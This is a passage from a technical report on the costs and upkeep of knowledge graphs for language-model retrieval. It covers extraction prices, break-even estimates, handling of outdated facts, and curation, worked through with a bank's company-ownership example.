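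Freebase's estimated cost per triple is about 16 times NELL's and 270 times YAGO's. *A Survey on State-of-the-art Techniques for Knowledge Graphs Construction* (Hur, Janjua and Ahmed, 2021) gives a roughly similar range, with automation cutting the cost by a factor of 15 to 250. People spend time on every triple they enter, while a program costs about the same to write whether it produces a million triples or a billion. DBpedia's estimate also leaves out the work of Wikipedia's editors, who had already filled in the infoboxes it uses.

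The cheaper methods produced lower-quality graphs. Hur and colleagues cite a finding that only 19 percent of the triples in NELL-995, a research sample of NELL, conform to NELL's own schema. In such a graph, a place or a person may appear where a rule requires a company, and the rule will then find nothing or derive nonsense. DBpedia avoids much of this by using only structured boxes, but it lacks any facts the boxes omit, and almost half of its entities have fewer than five relations.

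### What language models charge for extraction

Extraction with a language model can cost less per statement than any graph in the table. In *BizSage*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph for a research assistant in economics and business. GPT-4o extracted concepts and relations from more than 130,000 papers, section by section, and a further step merged equivalent concepts. The graph has 3.8 million concepts and 9.7 million relations. The model calls cost about 7,300 dollars, which is under 6 cents per paper and less than a tenth of a cent per relation. This excludes the researchers' time, whereas Paulheim's estimates consist mostly of labour.

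Wu and colleagues also compared three extractors on 50 sections that people had annotated.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine concepts, % | 65.0 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| Relations the text supports, % | 44.4 | 88.2 | 94.4 |
| Correct merges, % | 42.9 | 92.3 | 93.3 |

They ruled out the small Qwen model because its errors compound when software merges the concepts, and GPT-5.5 because of its price. Rejecting GPT-5.5 was a closer decision than it looks. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, it costs twice as much as GPT-4o per token read and three times as much per token written. With the same number of tokens, using it would have added 7,300 to 14,600 dollars to the cost of the graph. If the sample represents the whole graph, it would also have prevented about 600,000 unsupported relations, at 1 to 2 cents each.

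Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the graph is used. Wu and colleagues run personalised PageRank on the graph to find sections, and the model then reads the original text, so the main harm from a false relation is that the model reads an irrelevant section. False relations would do more harm in a rule engine. If errors are independent, a chain of three relations is fully supported 69 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 84 percent with GPT-5.5.

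Checking can be much cheaper than a better extractor. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, spent about 200 dollars per 1,000 papers on extraction, and checks added roughly 1 percent. For each triple, the model also had to supply the sentence or paragraph that supports it. Three checks followed:

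1. Ordinary code tested whether the types of the two entities fit the relation in the ontology.
2. Ordinary code tested whether the quoted evidence really occurs in the paper.
3. A model judged whether the evidence supports the triple.

The first two checks need no model, and the third requires reading only a short quotation instead of a whole paper. Of 39,964 candidate triples, 23,327 passed the checks, and a judge rated 98.96 percent of those correct. That score doesn't account for correct triples among the 42 percent that the checks rejected, or for facts that the extractor missed. At these prices, each triple that passed cost about 1.7 cents.

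The cheapest triples may be of little use as grounding. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples that GPT-4.1 generated from memory for 14,136 dollars, or about a hundredth of a cent each. In an evaluation, 75.5 percent of triples were rated true and 19.5 percent false, which would mean almost 20 million false triples in the graph. Because the graph was built without documents, it can give GPT-4.1 little new information, but it may be useful for studying what the model has learned.

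### A worked bill

The model's charge for extraction depends on the tokens it reads and writes:

$$\text{bill} = \frac{T_{in}\,p_{in} + T_{out}\,p_{out}}{10^6}$$

Here $T_{in}$ and $T_{out}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the prices per million. Suppose a bank has 100,000 short news reports about companies such as Harbour Foods. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) gives logged token counts for 100 documents from SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts, which are of roughly similar length. Plain extraction read 2.50 million tokens and wrote 0.44 million. A version with extra model calls to check and clean the graph read 6.71 million and wrote 1.31 million. Scaling both up by 1,000 gives these bills, at OpenAI's prices and those in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*:

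| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Plain extraction | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $469 | $1,327 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $1,025 | $2,917 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $10,628 | $29,901 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $46,883 | $132,739 |

Both companies halve these prices for batch jobs, which suit archives that don't need to be indexed right away. By comparison, OpenAI's cheapest embedding model costs 2 cents per million tokens, so embedding 100,000 reports of 300 tokens each for passage search would cost 60 cents.

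Document length explains little of the cost of extraction. Plain extraction read about 25,000 tokens per abstract, though an abstract has only a few hundred. Most of the rest was presumably instructions, examples and earlier output, sent again in each of the seven or so calls per document. The cost therefore depends heavily on the design of the pipeline. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one benchmark collection HippoRAG read 3.05 million tokens and wrote 0.98 million, while LightRAG read 35.5 million and wrote 51.2 million. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, that comes to 1.79 dollars for HippoRAG and 68.50 dollars for LightRAG. The newer *UniGFM-RAG* (2026), which reuses HippoRAG's extraction method, needed about 4.8 million tokens per 1,000 documents, a sixth of the rate in the logs for plain extraction.

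Models that reason before they answer can cost much more, because providers charge for the hidden reasoning as output. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that in a related task, extracting outlines of ideas from about 600,000 documents, an average of 5,678 of the 6,765 output tokens per document were reasoning. If the counts from the SciERC logs include no reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned in the same proportion, plain extraction would cost about 3,800 dollars instead of 1,025.

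Even so, models are usually cheaper than people. In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026), GPT-4o extracted data from 278 papers on concrete for 1.17 dollars each. A person would have needed 21.6 minutes per paper, which would cost 7.20 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. The gap is only sixfold because the pipeline read an average of 257,000 tokens per paper. A current cheap model would widen it, though somebody still has to write the instructions and check samples of the output.

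### Designs that save money

If the source has a formal structure, software can build the graph without a model. For example, a parser can list which functions in a program call which others. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) compared such a graph with one that a model extracted from the same code. Building the parsed graph and answering 15 questions cost modestly more than using no graph. The extracted graph cost a much larger multiple of the no-graph baseline, mostly because of the extraction. The bank would make the same saving by building its graph from a share register.

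For ordinary text, Zhuang and colleagues skip relation extraction, the most expensive step. In LinearRAG, a small conventional program recognises the names in each sentence, and the graph records only which sentences and passages mention which entities, so building it uses no language-model tokens. They argue that relations are hard to extract correctly and that a model can read them in the original sentence anyway. For example, an extractor may turn "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" into a triple stating that he did.

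To find passages, LinearRAG spreads activation from the question's entities through sentences that resemble the question. If $M$ records which sentence mentions which entity, $\sigma$ holds each sentence's similarity to the question, and $a^{t}$ holds the entities' scores after round $t$, then

$$a^{t} = \max\left(M^{T}(\sigma \odot M a^{t-1}),\; a^{t-1}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Take the question "Who controls the owner of Fjord Cheese?" Fjord Cheese starts with a score of 1. Suppose the sentence "Lind Dairy owns all of Fjord Cheese" has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and the sentence about the purchase of Lind Dairy has 0.5. Lind Dairy scores 0.8 after one round, and Harbour Foods scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after two. Personalised PageRank then ranks the passages from these scores. Entities that score below a threshold drop out, so a threshold of 0.5 would lose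 Harbour Foods.

LinearRAG scored higher than every other graph system in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, but they designed it, and its graph can do less. Its relations have no names, so a rule engine can't derive who controls whom, and a query can't list the companies that Harbour Foods owns. A sentence about a milk delivery links two companies in the same way as a sentence about a takeover. This matters little if the graph is only used to find passages, but a developer who wants inference loses the main reason for having a graph.

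Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG*, announced in November 2024, postpones the work of the model until somebody asks a question. Conventional software picks out noun phrases, links those that occur together, and groups them into communities, without writing any summaries. For each question:

1. A model splits the question into three to five sub-questions.
2. Software ranks text chunks by similarity and communities by their best chunks.
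3. A model rates the relevance of chunks from the most promising communities until it runs out of relevant communities or reaches a fixed budget of tests.
4. A model extracts claims from the relevant chunks and writes the answer from them.

Microsoft reports that building LazyGraphRAG's index costs the same as indexing for passage search, and 0.1 percent as much as full GraphRAG's index. With a budget of 100 tests and a cheap model, a question also costs about as much as a passage search. At that setting, answers to broad questions were comparable to those of global search at less than a 700th of the cost. With 500 tests and a better model, LazyGraphRAG did better than every method it was compared with on 100 generated questions about 5,590 news articles, at 4 percent of global search's cost. If both comparisons used the same level of global search, a question costs at least 28 times as much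 at the 500-test setting as at the 100-test one. A language model judged these answers in pairs, and such verdicts can depend on the order of the answers.

Postponing the work suits an archive that people seldom search or that changes daily. When people search an archive often, the system repeats similar work, and the owner has no summaries to read. Microsoft still recommends a full index in some cases, partly because people can read its summaries as reports and partly because lazy search would probably work better over it than over the cheap one.

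A developer can also extract triples only from the passages that a search has found, as RAS does. *Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract triples of cause, relation and effect from the retrieved documents. Software then merges similar names, follows chains from the question's terms, and gives the model the best chains along with the original text. The method can't recover a passage that the search missed. Parekh and colleagues did not measure how often the search misses one, because their tests supplied either the right documents or a preselected set of 20.

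Extracting triples from $k$ documents for each of $N$ questions costs less than extracting them from all $n$ documents in advance only if $Nk < n$. For the bank's 100,000 reports and 20 documents per question, the two approaches cost the same at 5,000 questions, whatever the model's price. If the software stores the triples from each question, it never extracts from the same report twice, and the number of questions at which the costs are equal becomes much larger. But users have to wait for the extraction.

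### When a graph pays for itself

Let $N$ be the number of questions people ask over some period, $v$ the value of a correct answer in place of a wrong one, and $\Delta a$ the increase in the share of correct answers. Let $\Delta c$ be the extra cost of answering one question, $B$ the extra cost of building the graph, and $U$ the extra cost of keeping it correct over the period. The graph pays if

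$$N(v\,\Delta a - \Delta c) > B + U$$

Dividing by the term in brackets gives the number of questions needed, provided the term is positive. If it is zero, no number of questions is enough, and if it is negative, each question also adds to the loss.

Suppose that the bank's questions resemble those in 2WikiMultiHopQA. There, Zhuang and colleagues found that HippoRAG answered 59.9 percent correctly and a search for five passages 43.0 percent, so $\Delta a$ is 0.169. On the novels in GraphRAG-Bench, HippoRAG gave the model about 6,300 more tokens per question than passage search did. At GPT-6 Astra's price for reading, that makes $\Delta c$ about 6.3 cents. Let a correct answer be worth 1 dollar, or two minutes of an employee's time. Extraction with GPT-5.6 Luna costs 1,025 dollars. Assume 10,000 dollars for an engineer to set up the system and 5,000 for a year's corrections. Then

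$$N > \frac{1{,}025 + 10{,}000 + 5{,}000}{0.169 - 0.063} \approx 151{,}000$$

The bank would need more than 400 questions a day for the graph to pay for itself within a year. If a correct answer were worth 20 dollars, about 4,800 questions a year would be enough. Extraction accounts for only 6 percent of the total cost, so a cheaper model would hardly change the result.

The outcome depends more on the mix of questions. If the graph helps only with multi-hop questions, the bank still pays for the extra tokens on every question. When a correct answer is worth 1 dollar, the graph can recover its cost only if at least 37 percent of the questions are multi-hop or software sends only those to the graph. The gain of 16.9 points is probably also too high for current systems, because the comparison used GPT-4o-mini and a single search. With a gain of 3 points, as in the tests by Han and colleagues,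 no number of questions could repay the cost unless a correct answer were worth more than 2.11 dollars.

In the other case, extracting triples loses money however much a correct answer is worth. Zhuang and colleagues also tested the cancer guidelines from GraphRAG-Bench, where a model given five passages answered 61.7 percent of questions correctly. Every system that extracted triples scored lower, the best being HippoRAG 2 at 60.8 percent. With $\Delta a = -0.009$, the term in brackets is negative. At 1 dollar per correct answer and 100,000 questions, the bank would lose about 900 dollars from worse answers, on top of what it spent on the graph. Such a small difference could reverse in another setup, and in Xiang and colleagues' tests HippoRAG 2 led on three of the four tasks on these guidelines. LinearRAG reached 63.7 percent without extracting triples, and that gain of 2 points could justify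 its much smaller cost.

### Whether the structure keeps its value

The calculation assumes that the gain lasts, but Tim Kellogg, who designs AI systems, argues that it will shrink as models improve. His November 2026 blog post *Knowledge Graphs* (not the survey of the same name) draws on Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the AI methods that benefit most from growing computing power eventually outperform the rest. A schema that experts design by hand gains nothing from a better model. It also contains only what its designers thought important, and it "frequently misses a thing you thought was important".

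Breaking even would be much harder if the gain shrank over time. Suppose a graph's gain, before upkeep, is $G$ in the first year and halves every year after that. The total gain is then $G(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots) = 2G$, so a graph that does not recover at least half its building cost in the first year will never recover all of it.

So far, in tests on the same questions, the advantage of graphs has not declined steadily as models have become stronger. The objection also applies more to some parts of a graph than to others. Extraction by a language model gets better and cheaper with each new model, while the schema and the rules do not improve by themselves. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, Wu and colleagues' extraction would cost between about 580 and 880 dollars instead of 7,300. This drop in price is also a reason not to build a large graph before anybody needs it.

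Kellogg nevertheless keeps a graph of AI news, because current models are poor at listing things systematically. An agent reports anything that conflicts with the graph. When Kellogg tried this with plain notes, the agent needed so many instructions about what counts as surprising that they amounted to an ontology. A graph also lets ordinary code do work that would otherwise need a model for every question.

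In some fields, the expensive part of a graph already exists. Medicine has UMLS, a unified system of medical terms, and SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology, both of which *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) lists among graphs for particular domains. Climate scientists maintain standard names for models, experiments and variables, and NASA maintains a vocabulary for the earth sciences. Acharya and colleagues used fixed rules to convert the climate and earth science vocabularies and a database of place names into 456,563 relations, about 60 percent of all the relations in their graph. Only 6,530 distinct relations between entities came from statements in the 2,000 papers. Other people maintain the vocabularies for their own purposes, so a developer who reuses them avoids the cost of $B$ for that part and bears only some of the risk that it loses its value.

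A ready-made ontology supplies the names and rules of a field, but an organisation still has to extract the facts from its own documents. The ontology may also fit the data badly, as Orzechowski and colleagues found with UniProt's ontology. The bank would probably find standard definitions of companies and shareholdings, but it would still have to learn from its news reports that Harbour Foods had sold half of its stake.

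## What it costs to keep a graph correct

Suppose that the bank has built its graph, and this report arrives in September 2025:

> Harbour Foods sold half of its stake in Lind Dairy in June.

*MobileRAG* (2025) explains that adding the report to a passage collection takes one step and doesn't require a rebuild. But whenever somebody asks who controls Lind Dairy, the model has to reconcile this report with the one about the purchase.

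With a graph, somebody first has to remove the control triple and every fact that software derived from it. After that, each question needs only a lookup.

### Leaving both statements in the collection

Both reports about Harbour Foods are true, but an old statement often contradicts its replacement. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who moved from the team Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches statements naming either team about equally well. Murshed tested 468 Wikidata facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, and a similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53 percent of the questions.

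Two models then answered questions using the top five statements, with or without the year beside each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Evidence | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, most similar first | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| All versions, newest first | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
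| Latest version only | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

The last two rows had the same first statement for every question, so the older versions further down caused the whole difference between them. Showing the years nearly closed the gap. This fix takes almost no extra work for news reports, which already carry dates. But Murshed's statements are single sentences written from templates, and no question required arithmetic like halving a stake.

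Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, argues that passage retrieval can't avoid such errors. Yadav's company sells MemStrata, a memory system that retires old values. In the company's tests, a small model gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time when it had to answer from passages, and 0 to 3 percent of the time with MemStrata. Each test had only 20 to 30 cases, and Yadav had removed every sign in the text of which statement was newer. Murshed's results suggest that dates would have prevented most of these errors. *MemStrata* (2026), a later paper from the company, cautions that the product's newer scores are not "a proof that stale-fact errors have been eliminated".

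Yadav also found that sentences contradicting a stored fact had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.81, while sentences restating it had 0.80. For example, "the timeout is 3600 seconds" is very close to "the timeout is 1800 seconds". A program therefore can't use similarity to tell outdated statements from restatements, but it can look for triples with the same subject and relation and a different object.

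### Withdrawing derived facts

After forward chaining, the chain from Nordhavn Group to Fjord Cheese has three stated and three derived facts. The standard way to update them is the delete-and-rederive algorithm, which Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, describe in detail. It removes too much at first and then restores what still holds. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) expresses the removal as extra rules, one for each condition of an original rule. The control rule has two conditions, so it needs two:

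$$del(x,y) \wedge controls(y,z) \Rightarrow del(x,z)$$

$$controls(x,y) \wedge del(y,z) \Rightarrow del(x,z)$$

Here $del(x,y)$ marks the fact that $x$ controls $y$ for removal. For the sale, the algorithm works like this:

1. The editor marks (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy).
2. The engine applies the two rules to the old graph until they mark nothing new. They mark Harbour Foods' control of Fjord Cheese, and Nordhavn Group's control of Lind Dairy and of Fjord Cheese.
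3. The engine removes the four marked facts. It then puts back any that somebody had stated separately, or that a rule can still derive from what is left. Here there are none.
4. The engine adds any new facts, along with everything that follows from the new and restored ones.

Two triples remain, (Nordhavn Group, controls, Harbour Foods) and (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese).

Step 3 is necessary because a fact can have several derivations, and losing one doesn't make it false. But the step can also restore a false fact. If an old article said that Nordhavn Group controls Fjord Cheese, the extracted graph would hold that as a stated triple. Step 2 would remove it and step 3 would put it back, although the sale had made it false. The algorithm guarantees only that the derived facts match the stated ones, so someone still has to find every stated fact that the sale affects. This problem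 is especially likely in extracted graphs, because newspapers report consequences as well as causes.

Step 3 can also be slow. To check whether a fact still holds, the engine must run rules backwards from the conclusion, and Hu and colleagues show cases where this takes far longer than the original derivation. One alternative, the backward/forward algorithm, looks for another derivation before it deletes a fact, so it never deletes too much. Another is to count each fact's derivations and delete the fact when the count reaches zero. Counting alone fails with rules that can use their own conclusions as input, as the control rule does, because two facts derived from each other can keep each other's counts above zero forever. Hu and colleagues therefore added counts to the other two algorithms. The table gives each version's average time, in seconds, to delete 1,000 stated facts.

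| Data | Stated facts | Delete and rederive | With counts | Backward/forward | With counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial university data | 255 million | 1,186 | 179 | 32 | 1.2 |
| Chemical compounds | 289 million | 12.2 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Biological pathways | 12.5 million | 62.5 | 26.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Artificial network of paths | 3 million | 1,685 | 10.5 | 253 | 247 |

No algorithm was fastest in every case, and the size of the graph was a poor predictor of running time. On a dataset about archaeological finds, the backward/forward algorithm took 8 seconds to handle the deletion of one random set of 1,000 facts and 54 minutes for another. When many facts are deleted at once, deriving everything again can be faster. The better of the two versions with counts took as long as deriving everything again once 2 to 69 percent of the stated facts had been deleted, depending on the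 dataset.

The bank could also store no derived facts and apply the control rule only when somebody asks, so there would be nothing to withdraw. Before the sale, finding who ultimately controls Fjord Cheese takes four lookups, three to climb the chain and one to find that the graph records no controller for Nordhavn Group. After the sale, it takes two. This approach suits short chains and questions about one company at a time. Listing every pair of companies linked by control would mean repeating most of the derivation for each request, so storing derived facts makes sense when such requests are frequent and changes are rare.

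### Recording when facts held

Deleting the control triple also destroys the bank's record that Harbour Foods controlled Lind Dairy from 2021 to 2025. Temporal graph systems avoid this by marking when a fact stopped being true instead of deleting it. Many also keep two timelines. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls them valid time, when something was true, and transaction time, when the system recorded it.

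Graphiti, an open-source engine from the company Zep, stores four dates with each fact, as Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, explain. For Harbour Foods' control of Lind Dairy they might be:

| Held from | Held until | Recorded | Record ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | June 2025 | April 2021 | September 2025 |

If the bank made a loan in August 2025 on the assumption that Harbour Foods controlled Lind Dairy, an auditor could see that the assumption was false but matched what the graph contained at the time. The dates also show whether Harbour Foods controlled Lind Dairy in 2019, which triples without dates can't show. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping both timelines for agents that run for weeks or months, for regulated work, and for decisions that depend on past states. It considers preferring recent information enough for most short-lived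 agents.

Derived facts can have periods too. If one premise held from $s_1$ to $e_1$ and the other from $s_2$ to $e_2$, the conclusion held from $\max(s_1, s_2)$ to $\min(e_1, e_2)$, as long as the first date is earlier than the second. If Lind Dairy has owned Fjord Cheese since 2018, Harbour Foods controlled Fjord Cheese from March 2021 to June 2025. When an editor changes a date, the engine still has to correct every period that depends on it. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) extends the methods for withdrawing derived facts to rules with time intervals.

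Software also has to detect when a fact stops being true. Graphiti uses a language model to check whether a new fact contradicts related old ones, and if it does, records the old fact as ending when the new one begins. To end Harbour Foods' control, the model would have to infer from "sold half of its stake" that the company no longer held a majority, but a bare triple doesn't contain the 60 percent figure needed for that inference.

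*post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) relies mainly on a rule instead. The developer lists relations that can't both hold, such as ally and enemy, and when a later document states one that conflicts with an earlier relation, the system ends the earlier one. In Alexandre Dumas's musketeer novels, the rule ended the alliance of d'Artagnan and Aramis when a later book made them opponents. Such endings were rare, with 13 among the 3,976 relations extracted from the novels and 8 among the 4,830 from Boeing's annual reports. An earlier run on about 5 percent of each novel produced none, because no pair of characters came up twice.

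An update rule that is too broad marks facts as ended when they are still true. If a new object always replaces the old one, adding (Harbour Foods, controls, Olsen Creamery) would mark Harbour Foods' control of Lind Dairy as ended, so the rule is safe only for relations that have one value at a time. *MoM* (2026) reports a similar failure in a memory system for conversations. On questions about updated facts, dropping replaced facts cut outdated answers from 19.4 to 10.9 percent. But the system also treated each film a user watched as replacing the one before, and accuracy on questions that required counting or adding up past events fell to 15.2 percent.

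### What the dates are worth

Storing dates does little good if they don't reach the model. Murshed ran Graphiti on 150 of the changed facts, using Qwen2.5 14B for its decisions. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as ended, but its default search didn't use those markings. The model answered 59.3 percent of the questions correctly, barely more than the 57.3 percent it got from plain statements without dates. When Murshed made the search put current facts first, the score rose to 89.3 percent, still below the roughly 96 percent that plain statements with years reached on the full set of 468.

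Rajah also found that the dates in the prompt mattered most. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, writing each fact's period beside it raised accuracy on questions about time from 49.6 to 88.1 percent, averaged over four answering models. Accuracy on updated facts rose from 66.3 to 82.7 percent. These results are for Rajah's own system, but every version used the same graph, so the dates caused the gain. Adding them brought no gain on transcripts of company earnings calls, where the text already stated the quarter.

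Other developers' results for their own systems are mixed:

- *TGMS* (2026) describes a system in which the model only plans a query and reports the result, while fixed operators work with both timelines. It scored 40.8 percent on 94 questions about a network of messages, against 10.6 for passage search and 15.2 for a model writing graph queries. The operators do the arithmetic as well, so not all of the gain comes from the dates.
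- Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, found the needed evidence in the first ten results for 80 percent of questions about updated facts when they searched the graph as it stood at a given time. On questions about the order of events, the same search lowered the figure from 50 to 37.5 percent.
- Zep reports that its system answered in 2.6 seconds from 1,600 tokens, against 28.9 seconds from 115,000 tokens when GPT-4o read the whole history. Rasmussen and colleagues, who work there, report accuracy gains of up to 18.5 percent on LongMemEval. Both comparisons are with reading everything, so they don't show an advantage over searching dated passages.

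A model can answer wrongly even when the evidence includes the correct, current fact. *SAGE* (2026) traces the errors of one graph memory on 110 questions. The system had stored the needed facts every time. In 27 cases the search couldn't reach them through the graph, in 27 it ranked them too low, and in 18 the model had them but answered wrongly. One question asked how many stars a Starbucks customer needed for gold status. The new figure, 120, came first and the old one, 125, third, but the model didn't treat the new figure as a replacement.

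Documents that arrive out of order also cause errors. If the bank loads an archive of old news after the 2025 report, a system that treats the latest arrival as current will restore Harbour Foods' control. When Murshed simulated such late reports for a quarter of the facts, the current statement came first for 73 percent of the questions instead of 97 percent. A version that replaced a fact only if the new one had a later date stayed at 97 percent, but fell to 49 percent when Murshed shuffled the dates. So a developer has to know whether the dates on the documents or the order in which they arrive is more reliable.

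### Updating an extracted graph

Extracting the new facts is the cheapest part of updating an extracted graph. Extraction with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost 1,025 dollars per 100,000 reports, so a bank that receives 100 reports a day would pay about 1 dollar a day. Rebuilding a graph of 100,000 reports every night would cost a thousand times as much. Incremental updating is therefore the obvious choice, but the resulting graph can drift from what a rebuild would produce.

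Small extractors also miss updates that people mention in passing. *MoM* reports that, with a 4-billion-parameter extractor, 33.3 percent of answers about updated facts were out of date, which was worse than reading the raw conversation. A 35-billion-parameter extractor reduced this to 20.4 percent. However, the software seldom matched two versions of the same fact, so many old values stayed in the store under slightly different names.

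Murshed tested what happens when later statements use short forms of names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A system that required the full name ranked the current statement first for 16.9 percent of the questions, down from 97.2 percent. Matching by shared letters raised the figure to 71.4 percent, and also matching the name in the question to a stored entity raised it to 83.1 percent. In the dairy graph, a system that required the full name would leave the old owner of "Lind Dairy" in place after a report that "Lind" has a new owner.

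Merging names too freely combines different entities into one. In *Lightfoot*, Allu (2026) built a test collection of customer accounts and orders with similar names. Allu's system, which merges names above a similarity threshold, combined 201 of the 240 names into 73 false entities, one of them made from 27 accounts. A rule that names with different numbers never match fixed this, but it would not separate Lind the dairy from Lind the shipping company.

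Summaries of communities are the hardest part to update. According to *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), LightRAG and HippoRAG accept new documents without a rebuild, but methods that cluster entities into communities still need one. Developers have two ways around this:

- They can put each new entity into an existing community. Graphiti assigns it to the community most common among its neighbours, and *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) describes a similar plan for Microsoft's GraphRAG. Rasmussen and colleagues concede that the communities gradually diverge from those of a full run, so they need periodic refreshes.
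- They can rewrite only the affected summaries. *EraRAG* (2025) describes a system that groups similar passages and re-summarises only the groups that new text changes, along with the higher-level summaries built on them. The cost grows with the number of new passages and not with the size of the collection. *Position* (2026) puts the saving in update time at 95 percent.

Removing documents is harder still, and an organisation may have to do it when a contract ends or someone invokes a right to erasure. Allu reviewed 17 open-source graph frameworks. Only five could delete a document, and none included a test that the resulting graph matched one built without that document. Allu then had several systems delete 10 percent of a collection of 11,402 passages. HippoRAG 2 took 9 seconds and Allu's own system took 14, both without model calls. LightRAG took 3.7 hours and 2,187 model calls because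 it had to rewrite the description of every entity mentioned in the deleted passages. Fast-graphrag can't delete documents, so its users would have to rebuild the graph.

HippoRAG 2's graph matched one rebuilt from scratch on the ordinary collection, apart from rounding. On the collection of similar account names, it had 7,558 synonym links, while the rebuilt graph had 8,123. The system keeps at most 100 links per entity, and when a linked entity disappears, it doesn't replace it with the next closest one. A passage index has no synonym links or summaries to repair.

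After the 2025 sale, the bank needs to end the control triple but keep its source, the 2021 report, because the purchase did happen. A system that handles deletions perfectly may therefore still leave the triple in place.

### Who keeps a curated graph correct

People do much of this work in curated graphs. *Analysing the Requirements for an Open Research Knowledge Graph* (Brack, Hoppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wikidata had 92 million entities and almost 27,000 active contributors in January 2021. That is about 3,400 entities per contributor, and Wikidata has since grown by about a third. No volunteer can regularly check thousands of entries, so most facts stay current only if a program imports the change or someone happens to notice it. A small private company such as Lind Dairy will probably get less attention than a head of government.

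A developer who relies on a public graph also depends on its owner. Google stopped correcting Freebase when it closed the graph, and question sets built on Freebase still reward outdated answers. Developers who moved to Wikidata couldn't just copy the triples, because the two graphs use different identifiers and relation names. They also had to rewrite saved queries, and a planner trained to produce Freebase's relations can't simply switch to Wikidata's.

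Differing definitions cause similar trouble inside a firm. Suppose the bank's credit department counts a company as controlled when one holder has more than half of the shares, while its compliance department requires only 30 percent. After the sale, Harbour Foods holds exactly 30 percent of Lind Dairy, so the control triple is still true for compliance but false for credit. A single "controls" relation can't serve both departments. The graph needs either two relations with separate rules or a record of the size of each holding, so that either rule can be applied. A passage that states the percentages lets each reader apply their own definition.

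Someone has to choose between these designs, communicate the choice to the people and programs that use the graph, and rerun the rules when a definition changes. Without an owner who does this, the written definitions and the data stop matching, as in the private graph where 94 percent of the triples used a different identifier from the one in the ontology. The owner also decides what happens to doubtful facts. According to *Knowledge Graphs*, a Nile University chapter with the same title as the 2020 survey, specialists usually check extracted graphs by hand and give the final approval.

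The 5,000 dollars a year for corrections in the bank's break-even calculation would pay for 250 hours of this work at 20 dollars an hour. That is about 25 seconds for each of the 36,500 new reports, too little to read them all. The bank could send its specialist only the reports that appear to end a stored fact. In Rajah's two collections, that would have meant 21 cases among almost 9,000 relations. But the specialist would not see the changes that the software missed.
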